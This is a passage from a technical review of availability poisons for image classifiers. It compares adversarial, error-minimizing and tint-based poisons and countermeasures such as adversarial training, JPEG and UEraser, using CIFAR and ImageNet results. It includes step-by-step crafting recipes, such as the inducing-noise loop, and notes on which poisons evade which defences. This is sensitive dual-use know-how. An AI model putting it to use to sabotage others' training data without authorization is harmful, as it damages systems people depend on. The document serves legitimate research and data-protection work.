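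The choice of criterion and the quality of the rerun can both affect which method looks best. The new poison that Zhu and colleagues propose leaves a ResNet-18 with 9.95% accuracy, the lowest figure in their comparison. Fowl's group originally reported even lower accuracies for adversarial poisoning, 6.25% untargeted and 7.25% class-targeted. The new method comes out ahead only because the rerun of adversarial poisoning gave 11.21%. The rerun wasn't necessarily careless, since a victim that trains for twice as long at a different learning rate may be less vulnerable. But when both methods leave accuracy near chance, a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that one is better.

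Neither of the 2026 comparisons includes a hypocritical poison made with a fixed surrogate. Tao and colleagues compared all three kinds in 2022, and the hypocritical poison was by far the weakest under ordinary training, with 75.92%.

### Other victims and more classes

Zhu and colleagues crafted each poison once, with a ResNet-18, and trained eight kinds of network on it. Their CIFAR-10 results show how much the ranking of the poisons depends on the victim network. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network from 1998. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. The last two networks in the table are fully connected, so their architecture does not encode which pixels are adjacent.

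| Victim | Clean training images | Adversarial poison | Error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 11.21% | 24.17% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.16% | 11.66% | 23.57% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.91% | 11.80% | 24.87% |
| Wide ResNet (34 layers) | 96.03% | 11.28% | 24.25% |
| ViT-B | 90.92% | 24.21% | 27.35% |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 31.38% | 26.30% |
| Fully connected, three layers | 62.12% | 61.03% | 28.54% |
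| Fully connected, two layers | 56.15% | 55.78% | 32.50% |

The adversarial poison is stronger than error-minimizing noise on the four deep convolutional networks, by about 13 points on the ResNet-18 and by similar margins on the other three. The two are about equally strong on the transformer. On the fully connected networks, the adversarial poison does almost nothing, while error-minimizing noise halves or nearly halves the accuracy.

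The adversarial perturbations consist of features that a deep convolutional surrogate uses to tell classes apart. A small fully connected network probably cannot detect most of them, so it learns from the visible image content as it would from clean data. Error-minimizing noise evidently contains simpler patterns that any of these networks can detect. In support of this reading, Zhu and colleagues also found that a linear classifier separates the classes about as poorly in adversarially poisoned data as in clean data.

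A victim who trains a three-layer fully connected network on the adversarial poison gets 61.03% accuracy, slightly more than the 57.30% that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found at the best epoch of a ResNet-18. The victim also needs no clean images for early stopping. The two figures come from different experiments, and 61% is still poor by modern standards. But the result shows that a ResNet-18's peak accuracy is not an upper limit on what a victim could get from the poisoned data.

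With more classes, the order changes again. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the four deep convolutional networks reached between 3.16% and 4.51% accuracy under the adversarial poison of Zhu and colleagues, and between 2.09% and 2.69% under error-minimizing noise. The transformer showed the opposite order, with 3.23% under the adversarial poison and 4.25% under error-minimizing noise. Random guessing would score 1%. The gaps are at most about two and a half points and all the networks are useless, so both poisons seem to work about equally well here.

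Error-minimizing noise also works on larger images. In the same study, it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 1.26% on the first 100 classes of ImageNet. When Yu and Sakuma reran the class-targeted poison on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 21.8%, with three times the usual budget. The two studies used different subsets and training routines, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the large advantage of adversarial poisons on CIFAR-10 cannot be assumed to hold in general.

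Zhu and colleagues also perturbed a single class and left the others clean, much like one person protecting their own pictures in a large photo collection. When they perturbed only the airplanes of CIFAR-10, a network trained on clean data recognised 95.9% of clean airplanes, one trained on the error-minimizing version 2.2%, and one trained on the adversarial version 0.2%. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 95% in every case. For one class of CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 88%, 8% and 3%. That class has only 100 test images, so the two poisons differ by five images. Either poison largely prevents a network from recognising a class when the rest of the training set is clean. Experiments by Chen and colleagues had already suggested this for class-targeted poisons.

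### What each poison demands of its maker

Adversarial and hypocritical poisoning both require a surrogate model already trained on clean images. Fowl and colleagues list this as one of their method's two main limitations, along with its failure against adversarial training. They note that adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on different datasets, so a poisoner might be able to use a surrogate trained on other data, but they did not test this.

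Generating error-minimizing noise doesn't require a trained network, but its sample-wise form requires all the images at once. An adversarial poisoner can instead perturb new photographs as they arrive.

This advantage is real but limited. With class-wise noise, the platform could compute the ten patterns once and add to each later picture the pattern for its class. It might also freeze the network from the alternating optimisation and perturb each new image to lower that network's loss. This would be close to a hypocritical attack, except that the surrogate would have learned the noise. It is unclear whether the resulting noise would be as strong as the original.

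Neither method is clearly faster to compute. Fowl and colleagues put a typical CIFAR-10 run, including surrogate training, at about six hours on four graphics processors, or 24 processor-hours. Using a pretrained surrogate and a single random start per image reduces this to roughly three processor-hours. Zhu and colleagues report that their new method takes about 3.6 hours, one and a half times as long as error-minimizing noise, which would therefore take about 2.4 hours. Times for poisons made with a fixed surrogate range from 38.5 minutes for Tao and colleagues' hypocritical poison to 11 hours for Liu and colleagues' class-targeted one.

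The poisons that take the least compute are now made without deep networks. Liu and colleagues craft theirs with a linear classifier in under a minute on one graphics processor, and it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 12.77%. In their tests, accuracy was higher under both error-minimizing noise and the class-targeted adversarial poison, but lower under the self-ensemble poison of Chen and colleagues.

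## Adversarial poisons under perceptual and low-frequency constraints

Most of the poisons described so far change each pixel value by at most 8/255. This limit is easy to enforce, but it only roughly tracks what people notice, and it allows any mixture of fine grain and smooth shading. A data owner might want a poison that is harder to see, or one made of smooth changes, which survive blurring and compression better than grain does. Test-time attacks can meet either requirement, but there is much less evidence that these attacks also make good poisons.

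### Why a limit per pixel is a poor measure of visibility

The $\ell_\infty$ limit restricts only the largest change to any value. A poisoner can use the whole budget by brightening the entire picture by 8 levels, raising and lowering neighbouring pixels in a fine pattern, or adding a broad blotch to a clear sky, but these changes are not equally visible. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), a study of test-time attacks, found that smooth perturbations are visible at 16/255.

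The limit also rules out changes that nobody would notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, for example, changes the values along a sharp black-and-white edge by the full 255 levels.

Researchers often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) as a check on image quality. With pixel values from 0 to 255, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared change per value, and a higher PSNR means a smaller change. Liu and colleagues note that many people regard a PSNR above 30 decibels (dB), together with a structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.95, as a sign of high quality. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. Nearly all the poisons in their comparison pass. But a perturbation that moves every value by exactly 8 levels already has a PSNR of 30.07 dB, so no poison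 within the usual budget can fail the PSNR half of the test.

*Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Meng, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports PSNR on a subset of ImageNet. The adversarial poison of Fowl's group had a PSNR of 35.86 dB and error-minimizing noise had 34.17 dB, which correspond to typical pixel changes of about 4 and 5 levels on the 0–255 scale. The adversarial poison is therefore slightly fainter by this measure, but PSNR does not account for where in the image the changes fall.

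### Perceptual distance and the discrete cosine transform

A perceptual distance tries to score how different two pictures look. The best-known example is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It feeds both pictures through a trained network and compares the network's internal features at several layers:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\phi_l(x')_{hw}\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

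Here $\phi_l(x)_{hw}$ is the normalised feature vector of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer's grid. The weights $w_l$ come from human judgments of which of two distorted patches looks more like the original.

An attacker can replace the pixel limit with the condition $d(x,x+\delta)\le\tau$. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) introduced two test-time attacks that do this. One adapts PGD to the new limit, and the other adds a penalty to the attack's objective that is zero until the distance exceeds $\tau$.

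*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used imperceptible perturbations to reverse LPIPS's ranking of which picture was closer to a reference, and *R-LPIPS* (2023) found that ordinary PGD also misleads it. An attacker who optimises against LPIPS may therefore find pictures that score as similar but don't look it. LPIPS limits may also constrain poisons too tightly. Adversarial poisons work by moving a network's features, and LPIPS measures how far a network's features have moved. An LPIPS limit could therefore weaken a poison more than the poison's visibility to people would justify, although nobody seems to have measured this.

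A low-frequency constraint limits the kind of pattern instead. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a $d\times d$ perturbation as a sum of cosine waves, from a flat tint up to alternation between neighbouring pixels. The strength of each wave is

$$v_{ij}=c_ic_j\sum_{a=0}^{d-1}\sum_{b=0}^{d-1}\delta_{ab}\cos\frac{\pi(2a+1)i}{2d}\cos\frac{\pi(2b+1)j}{2d},$$

with scaling constants $c_i$ and $c_j$. The coefficient $v_{00}$ measures the flat tint, and larger $i$ and $j$ mean finer detail. To keep only smooth components, the attacker sets every coefficient with $i\ge n$ or $j\ge n$ to zero and inverts the transform:

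$$\delta_{\text{low}}=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(M\odot\mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big),\qquad M_{ij}=1\ \text{if}\ i,j<n,\ \text{otherwise}\ 0.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and $n=8$, this leaves 64 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, searched only among smooth perturbations and consistently found attacks nearly as good as unrestricted ones, until the search space became too small. Perceptual and low-frequency constraints can conflict, however, because smooth changes may be easier to see.

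### Colour and spatial attacks as poisons

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested three poisons whose attacks limit changes with other measures of perceptual similarity instead of the usual pixel limit. The first uses ReColorAdv, which changes an image's colours with a single function, so every pixel of a given colour becomes the same new colour. The second adds StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly out of position, and the third also adds an ordinary perturbation to each pixel. All three attacks took 100 steps against a ResNet-18 surrogate. The researchers report no figures for how visible the results are.

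The researchers measured transfer on the same four clean-trained networks they used for the PGD poisons: a ResNet-18, a VGG-19, a MobileNet and a GoogLeNet. The table shows the average share of images that these networks misclassified, alongside the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim. The random noise in the last row has one pattern per class and was made without attacking a network.

| Poison | Images misclassified, average of four networks | Victim's peak accuracy | Victim's final accuracy |
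|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59.64% | 87.09% | 86.93% |
| Colour and spatial | 84.52% | 83.82% | 83.37% |
| Colour, spatial and additive | 91.13% | 80.31% | 80.00% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 17.34% | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 91.70% | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Random class-wise noise | 12.14% | 66.58% | 11.64% |

The combined attack fooled the four networks as often as 250-step PGD did, but the victim trained on its images still finished at 80% accuracy. Ten-step PGD fooled the networks only about five points more often than random noise did, yet its victim finished at 61.84%. The combined attack was stronger by peak accuracy, since its victim peaked about three points lower. That victim barely declined after its peak, whereas the ten-step PGD victim lost more than 21 points. The colour and spatial changes apparently did not give the victim a misleading pattern that it came to rely on as training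 went on.

### Does transfer predict the strength of a poison?

The combined attack of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues shows that a poison that fools more networks isn't always stronger. Transfer isn't necessary either, since random class-wise noise rarely fools other networks and still ruins the victim model's test accuracy.

Their figures support a narrower version of the rule. They made six poisons with PGD or its variant MI-FGSM, all within 8/255. Ranking these by transfer gives nearly the same order as ranking them by final or peak accuracy. In each case only one neighbouring pair is out of place, and the rank correlation is 0.94. The three colour and spatial poisons also grow stronger as transfer rises. But across all nine adversarial poisons, the rank correlation between transfer and strength at the end of training is only 0.10. Transfer seems to be informative among attacks of the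 same type and nearly useless for comparing different types. Six poisons is a small sample, though, and the number of steps probably drives both transfer and strength.

Some of the mismatch may arise because they counted any wrong answer from a network as a successful transfer. Suppose a colour attack turns green frogs purple, and one network calls them birds while another calls them airplanes. Both answers count as successes, but a victim that trains on purple frogs labelled "frog" learns nothing false about birds or airplanes. It would be better to count how often independent networks assign an image to the class the attacker intended. When Nakkiran did this in 2019, the attack that transferred better also produced the stronger poison.

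The poison types also differ in more than their constraints. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe their PGD and MI-FGSM attacks as targeted but give no rule for choosing target classes in the colour and spatial attacks. If those attacks were untargeted, they could have pushed images toward scattered classes, which could explain some of the poisons' weakness. They also used a ResNet-50 surrogate to make the ten-step PGD poison but a ResNet-18 for the colour and spatial poisons.

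### Random low-frequency patterns

The same researchers made smooth poisons without attacking any network. For each class they drew an $n\times n$ block of random DCT coefficients per colour channel, set the other coefficients to zero, inverted the transform, and added the resulting pattern to every image of the class, keeping the perturbation within 8/255. These are not adversarial poisons, because the patterns contain no features of a wrong class. If they work, it is because the network can learn to predict the class from the pattern.

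| Size of the random DCT block | Victim's peak accuracy | Victim's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 53.51% | 45.36% |
| 3 × 3 | 43.36% | 42.71% |
| 4 × 4 | 48.59% | 48.59% |
| 5 × 5 | 47.16% | 29.12% |
| 6 × 6 | 51.04% | 39.40% |
| 7 × 7 | 53.72% | 32.74% |
| 8 × 8 | 75.96% | 41.54% |

All seven sets of smooth patterns reduced the victim's accuracy considerably, so a victim can learn from such patterns. None reduced it nearly as much as the class-wise pattern of four flat coloured patches, which left a final accuracy of 11.45%, although Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe patch patterns as slightly visible. Final accuracy shows no clear trend across the rows, probably because each row depends on one random draw of ten patterns. These results do not show whether an attack could place the features of a wrong class in the smooth components.

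### An adversarial poison with a perceptual penalty

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest published match to an adversarial poison under a perceptual constraint. Its poison, DUNE, is the sum of two perturbations. The first is a familiar class-targeted perturbation, made with 30 steps of PGD at 8/255, which pushes images of each class toward the class three places further along the class list. The second is a tint that adds a constant to each RGB channel, using the same three constants for every image in a class.

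A tint has only the coefficient $v_{00}$ in each channel, so it is the lowest-frequency change possible. The poisoner chooses the tint $\delta_c$ of each class to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta_c;\theta^*),g(y)\big)+\max(0,20-\mathrm{PSNR})+\max(0,0.80-\mathrm{SSIM})+\max(0,\mathrm{LPIPS}-0.03),$$

averaged over 1,000 images of the class. The first term draws the images towards the wrong class $g(y)$, and the others penalise a tint that is too conspicuous. The search uses no gradients. Ten candidate tints move for ten rounds, each drawn towards the best tint it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found.

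These limits are loose. A PSNR of 20 dB allows a root-mean-square change of 25.5 levels, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255, and a large enough gain in the first term can outweigh the penalty. The perceptual terms therefore mostly let the poisoner make larger changes than the usual limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report the thresholds but not the PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS of the finished images.

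They also tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10. "Ensemble" in the table means the surrogate was five checkpoints of one ResNet-18 instead of a single network.

| Parts of the poison | ResNet-18 victim | VGG19 victim |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | 28.59% | 30.56% |
| Tint | 32.41% | 29.67% |
| Both | 26.28% | 23.75% |
| Pixel perturbation, ensemble | 12.77% | 16.10% |
| Tint, ensemble | 20.70% | 18.28% |
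| Both, ensemble | 12.54% | 13.67% |

The tint alone did about as much damage as the pixel perturbation, which is surprising for a change with only three numbers per class. Random tints were far weaker. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues added one flat random colour per class at 8/255, the victim model kept 74.79% accuracy. Their method could produce only eight colours for ten classes, so at least two classes shared a colour. The DUNE tints could be larger, could differ for every class, and leaned towards a wrong class. The experiments do not separate the effects of these advantages.

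Adding the tint to the ensemble version of the pixel perturbation gained only 0.2 points against the ResNet-18, less than the variation between runs. The tint mainly helps against countermeasures. The ensemble helped much more, as it did for Chen and colleagues. Attacking several networks at once is a standard way to make adversarial examples transfer, so the ensemble's benefit fits the narrower rule about attacks of the same type, though Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not measure transfer.

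None of these runs removes only the perceptual penalty. No published experiment appears to change only the constraint on an adversarial poison, for example by replacing the 8/255 limit with an LPIPS limit or by confining the perturbation to the lowest DCT coefficients. Such an experiment would need to keep the surrogate, the number of steps and the target rule fixed, and to report visibility along with accuracy. Without it, we don't know how much an adversarial poison weakens when it is made smoother or less visible, except when this is done by shrinking the pixel budget, for example to 4/255. There also appears to be no hypocritical poison with a perceptual or low-frequency constraint.

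### Semantic and frequency-aware designs

Other recent designs constrain a poison's appearance or frequencies, but they are not adversarial. Meng and colleagues use an invertible neural network to hide a second picture inside each training image, so the perturbation contains recognisable shapes. On the ImageNet subset, the poisoned images had a PSNR of 36.25 dB, 0.39 dB higher than with the adversarial poison of Fowl's group. The typical pixel change was therefore 3.9 levels instead of 4.1, which is hardly a visible difference. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues reran the method on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached 10.28% accuracy. With the adversarial poison of Fowl's group, it reached 31.41%, with a standard deviation of 5.41 points.

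Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, spread an error-minimizing poison across all frequencies. At each step of training the network that generates the perturbations, their method deletes a random band of frequencies from the perturbed images, so the label must be predictable from the remaining bands. A term in the training objective also favors perturbations whose energy is spread evenly. The budget is still 8/255, and the method also compares the perturbed image with the original using SSIM and a network's features.

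A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images reached 9.41% accuracy, and 10.13% when a filter first removed the high frequencies from those images. Without the random deletion, the figures were 11.13% and 57.35%, evidently because the generator then put most of the useful signal into fine detail. The poison also worked at a budget of 2/255, with 11.00% accuracy without filtering, so the poisoner could make it fainter by lowering the budget.

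Cai and colleagues argue that existing poisons depend mainly on high frequencies. The same filtering raised accuracy from 10.03% to 52.16% for one rival method and from 13.54% to 54.16% for another, but only from 16.42% to 23.56% for class-wise error-minimizing noise. Their claim is therefore too broad even for the poisons they tested, which included no adversarial poison.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, studied victim models that start from a pretrained network and keep its early layers fixed. Their spectral analysis found that the perturbations of existing methods are relatively strong in the middle and high frequencies, where natural images have little energy. They argue that the fixed layers respond mostly to the smoother content of natural images and so filter the perturbations out. They propose an error-minimizing poison whose surrogate must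 keep its early features statistically similar to those of a reference network on clean images. With early layers pretrained on ImageNet, the victim reached 32.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this poison, compared with 65.19% under ordinary error-minimizing noise. When the victim trained from scratch, the accuracies were 12.34% and 18.47%, respectively. The similarity term applies to the surrogate's training and not directly to the perturbation. The perturbation has the usual 8/255 limit, and the researchers report no measure of its visibility.

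## How countermeasures change the ranking

The comparisons so far mostly assume ordinary training, with nothing beyond random flips and crops. In that setting, adversarial poisons usually do the most damage, error-minimizing noise comes second and hypocritical perturbations are far behind. A victim that suspects poisoning can use countermeasures, and one that uses a different training recipe may disturb the poison without knowing it. Several countermeasures change the ranking because they remove one kind of perturbation and leave another intact.

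### Seven countermeasures against one adversarial poison

Fowl and colleagues tested seven countermeasures against their class-targeted poison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An undefended ResNet-18 reaches 7.25% accuracy when trained on this poison and 94.56% when trained on clean images. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs.

| Countermeasure | What the victim does | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
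| Adversarial training | Trains on the most damaging image near each training image | 83.01% |
| Private training (DPSGD) | Caps each image's influence on a training step and adds noise | 24.61% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs the images | 11.94% |
| CutMix | Pastes a patch of one image into another | 10.09% |
| Cutout | Blanks out part of each image | 8.11% |
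| Random noise | Adds noise of up to 8/255 | 6.55% |

Only adversarial training gives the victim a usable network. The other countermeasures probably fail because they leave the perturbations matched with their labels. If Mixup blends 70% of a dog with 30% of a ship, it blends their perturbations and labels in the same proportions. Cutout removes the pattern from only part of the picture. Random noise is unrelated to the label, so a network learns to ignore the noise and still picks up the pattern.

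Private training, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, is designed to stop a model from revealing its training examples. It can weaken a poison that depends on a few unusual images. In an availability poison, all 50,000 images contain the same false associations, so limiting each image's influence does not change the direction of their combined effect on the network. Private training also tends to reduce accuracy considerably on its own, which may partly explain the 24.61%.

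### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training works because a network that does well on every image within 8/255 of the poisoned one also does well on the clean original, as Tao's group proved.

Adversarial training, in which the victim trains on the most damaging version of each image it can find, defeats both main kinds of poison. It reverses the wrong-class features that an adversarial poison adds, so the victim gains little by relying on them. Against error-minimizing noise, Wang and colleagues point out, it raises the loss again, so the network has to learn from the visible content of the image.

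The 83.01% is about 11.5 points below the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on clean images. Most of that gap comes from adversarial training itself, because the ResNet-18s that Tao's group adversarially trained reached only about 82% and 85% on clean images. The loss is larger on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy falls from 76.13% under ordinary training to 47.91% under adversarial training, without any poison.

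Adversarial training with seven PGD steps per image also takes eight forward-backward passes per training step instead of one. A victim who trains this way on CIFAR-10 ends up with about the same accuracy as one who trains normally on a clean tenth of the set. A data owner who uses an adversarial poison can therefore still expect to make the photographs less useful, even to a scraper who knows the best-established defence.

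Experiments by Tao's group in 2022 showed that adversarial training at the usual budget of 8/255 greatly reduces the differences in clean accuracy between the three kinds of poison.

### Inducing noise

The poison that Wang and colleagues designed to defeat adversarial training, which they call inducing noise, combines a fixed wrong class with a robust surrogate that grows alongside the poison. The poisoner proceeds as follows:

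1. Start with an untrained network and a random perturbation for each image, within a budget of 32/255.
2. Run 60 steps of PGD on each image to move it towards the next class in the list.
3. Adversarially train the network for 30 steps on the perturbed images, labelled with that next class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network assigns 99% of the perturbed images to the next class, then publish the images with their correct labels.

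The loop usually ends within five rounds, less than one pass through the data. In CIFAR-10, the class after "dog" is "frog", so the dog pictures acquire frog features that a small perturbation cannot easily erase. The victim model therefore still associates these features with the label "dog", even under adversarial training.

The victim's accuracy under attack was 0.6% when the poisoner trained the surrogate together with the poison, compared with 31.4% when the poisoner used a robust surrogate trained beforehand on clean images.

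The table shows how adversarially trained ResNet-18s did on three datasets. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. The defence budget is 8/255, a quarter of the poison budget.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.14% / 51.71% | 91.43% / 56.88% | 57.52% / 27.18% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 73.42% / 13.34% | 58.54% / 2.84% | 51.45% / 21.84% |
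| Adversarial poison of Fowl's group | 78.83% / 47.89% | 87.52% / 43.49% | 51.21% / 24.81% |
| Inducing noise | 56.52% / 0.57% | 63.88% / 0.46% | 46.72% / 11.52% |

Here, error-minimizing noise does more damage than the adversarial poison on CIFAR-10 and SVHN by both measures, reversing their usual order. On SVHN it even lowers clean accuracy more than inducing noise does. Wang and colleagues write that adversarial training easily removes both earlier poisons. At a poison budget of 32/255, this is roughly true of the adversarial poison but not of error-minimizing noise, which cut accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 38 points. This is probably because the defender cannot erase a simple pattern four times larger than the defence budget, while an adversarially trained network does not rely on fine non-robust features even when they are large.

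Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that robust features are not strictly necessary for fooling adversarial training, although their paper describes them as necessary. When they replaced adversarial training with ordinary training in step 3, the poison still reduced the victim's clean accuracy by about 16 points and its accuracy under attack by about 46. Using the robust surrogate reduced them by another 13 and 5 points, respectively. The joint training and the consistent wrong class thus account for much of the effect, at least at this large budget.

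A victim can weaken inducing noise by defending with a larger budget. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Budget for adversarial training | Clean training images | Inducing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62% | 18.05% |
| 4/255 | 90.17% | 22.16% |
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 56.52% |
| 16/255 | 67.94% | 67.36% |
| 32/255 | 34.50% | 32.53% |

Adversarial training at 16/255, only half the poisoner's budget, leaves the poison with almost no effect on clean accuracy. But training with so large a budget itself lowers accuracy, so the victim reaches at most 67.36%. Clean images help much more. When a fifth of the training set was clean and the rest poisoned, the victim reached 80.57%, compared with 73.98% from the clean fifth alone.

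A developer might notice that something is wrong even without clean images. Under attack, a ResNet-18 correctly classified about 70% of its training images when trained on clean data and more than 95% when trained on inducing noise. Such a close fit is unusual for adversarial training. Inducing noise also cannot be compared directly with the other poisons as a form of protection, because a change of 32 levels out of 255 is far easier to see than one of 8.

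### Grayscale and JPEG

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) tested much simpler countermeasures that the victim applies to the images before training. Converting the images to grayscale raised accuracy to 93.01% on error-minimizing noise, almost as high as training on clean data, but gave only 9.11% on the class-targeted adversarial poison. JPEG compression worked on all three kinds of poison, giving 81.50% on error-minimizing noise, 85.45% on hypocritical perturbations and 83.87% on the adversarial poison.

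They trace the difference to how far the surrogate network was trained. Networks tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones, so a perturbation crafted on a slightly trained network, such as error-minimizing noise, is mostly smooth. Adversarial and hypocritical poisons are crafted on fully trained networks, which also use fine detail, so their perturbations are mostly high-frequency. For this countermeasure, the surrogate's level of training therefore matters more than whether the poisoner minimizes or maximizes the loss. This fits the finding by Cai's group that filtering out high frequencies barely weakened class-wise error-minimizing noise.

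Grayscale conversion replaces the three colour values of a pixel with a weighted sum, $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$. A perturbation that raises red by 8 levels and lowers green by 4 changes this sum by only 0.04. The conversion therefore removes smooth colour differences but keeps fine detail in brightness, and the adversarial poison evidently contains plenty of that detail.

JPEG separates brightness from colour, splits the image into 8×8-pixel blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform to each block. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. At quality 10 out of 100, the standard brightness table has a step size of 80 for the block's average and 255 for its finest detail.

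JPEG's transform, with its usual scaling, preserves the sum of squares, so if a poison changes each of the 64 values in a block by at most 8 levels, no coefficient can change by more than $\sqrt{64\times8^2}=64$. The highest-frequency coefficient of a natural image is usually close to zero, and any value below 127.5 rounds to zero, so a perturbation at that frequency disappears. A flat tint of 8 levels changes the first coefficient by 64, where the rounding step is 80. The rounded value therefore moves up a whole step in about four blocks out of five, so the tint survives on average.

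JPEG nevertheless removes most of the effect of error-minimizing noise, probably because it stores colour more coarsely than brightness. Its rounding may also explain why JPEG works where blurring failed in the test by Fowl's group. Rounding can delete a fine pattern, whereas blurring only makes it fainter by a constant factor, and a network can still learn a faint pattern that appears in every image of a class.

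Training on compressed images took about a seventh as long as adversarial training and gave similar accuracy. A scraper who does not know which poison the data contains could compress everything. For the data owner, error-minimizing noise is the riskier choice, since converting the images to grayscale undoes it almost completely. To counter the adversarial poison, the scraper has to use a method that also destroys some detail in the photographs.

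### Augmentation that looks for the hardest version

The augmentations that Fowl and colleagues tested hardly helped, but a stronger kind works well against both poisons. In 2023, researchers introduced UEraser, which makes several altered copies of each training image and trains the network on the copy with the highest loss. The alterations include swapping the colour channels, distorting the image with a random cloud-like pattern and applying a randomly chosen standard transformation. Copies that keep the poison's pattern have a low loss, so the network mostly trains on copies in which the pattern is damaged. This resembles adversarial training, but it searches over transformations of the whole image instead of small changes to each pixel.

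In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) reran UEraser on CIFAR-10 with poisons at 8/255. They trained on the hardest augmented copy of each image for the first 50 epochs and on a single random copy for the other 150.

| Victim trained with UEraser | No poison | Error-minimizing noise | Class-targeted adversarial poison |
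|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.93% | 83.88% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.44% | 86.13% | 89.10% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.22% | 81.31% | 87.5% |

The adversarial poison is the weaker of the two on all three networks, by 3 to 6 points, so UEraser, too, reverses the usual order. It is also a better defence than adversarial training, since a ResNet-18 trained with it is only about 6 points less accurate than one trained ordinarily on clean data. The disadvantage is again the extra computation. According to Dang and colleagues, UEraser extends the training of a ResNet-18 from 30 epochs to 200. Applying two of its transformations in an unfavourable order also lowered accuracy on error-minimizing noise from 83.88% to 69.24%.

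Dang and colleagues' method searches for transformations instead of using a hand-picked list. It trains a surrogate on the poisoned images until the surrogate relies on the poison, then uses gradients to find combinations of up to 18 transformations that raise the surrogate's loss without changing the picture too much. Against error-minimizing noise, a ResNet-18 reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 77.29% when transformations were drawn at random from the same list, and both results are below UEraser's. Training with the learned transformations but without selecting the hardest copy left accuracy near 25%, so the selection seems to matter more than the list.

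The paper reports the same two accuracies, 80.0% and 77.29%, for the adversarial poison on the ResNet-18. Separate training runs on different data would be very unlikely to agree to the second decimal, so one set of figures may be a copying error. On the ResNet-50, the learned transformations gave 83.09% on error-minimizing noise and 83.17% on the adversarial poison. At best, these results suggest the learned method works about equally well against both poisons. The UEraser figures differ from poison to poison and are more credible.

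### Victims that start from pretrained weights

Many developers download a network already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and continue training it on their own images, rather than starting from random parameters. This practice, called fine-tuning, may defeat a poison even if the developer does not intend it to.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise. It reached 16.42% accuracy when initialized randomly and 61.82% when initialized with ImageNet weights. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. A pretrained network can already tell dogs from ships, so it can lower its loss by using the visible content before it learns to rely on the noise.

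How much protection remains depends on the data and on what the network learned in pretraining. The table shows the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 after fine-tuning. The last column is for BAIT, a poison that Li and colleagues designed for pretrained networks.

| Dataset | Clean images | Error-minimizing noise | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.10% | 61.82% | 14.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.73% | 55.53% | 20.77% |
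| SVHN | 90.96% | 37.55% | 14.37% |

On CIFAR-100, the noise had practically no effect. It worked better on SVHN, whose house numbers have less in common with ImageNet photographs. A network pretrained on SVHN and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with the noise reached only 28.33% accuracy. Crafting the noise on an ImageNet-pretrained surrogate hardly helped the data owner, since a ResNet-18 victim still reached 59.84% on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-11 reached 80.90%.

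Pretrained early layers help more than later ones against error-minimizing noise. Wang, Ni and colleagues froze different parts of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained the rest on images with this noise. Accuracy was 64.93% with the first two of the network's four blocks frozen, 43.15% with the last two frozen, and 18.47% for a network trained without frozen layers or pretrained weights. They attribute the early layers' advantage to those layers filtering out perturbations that do not resemble natural images.

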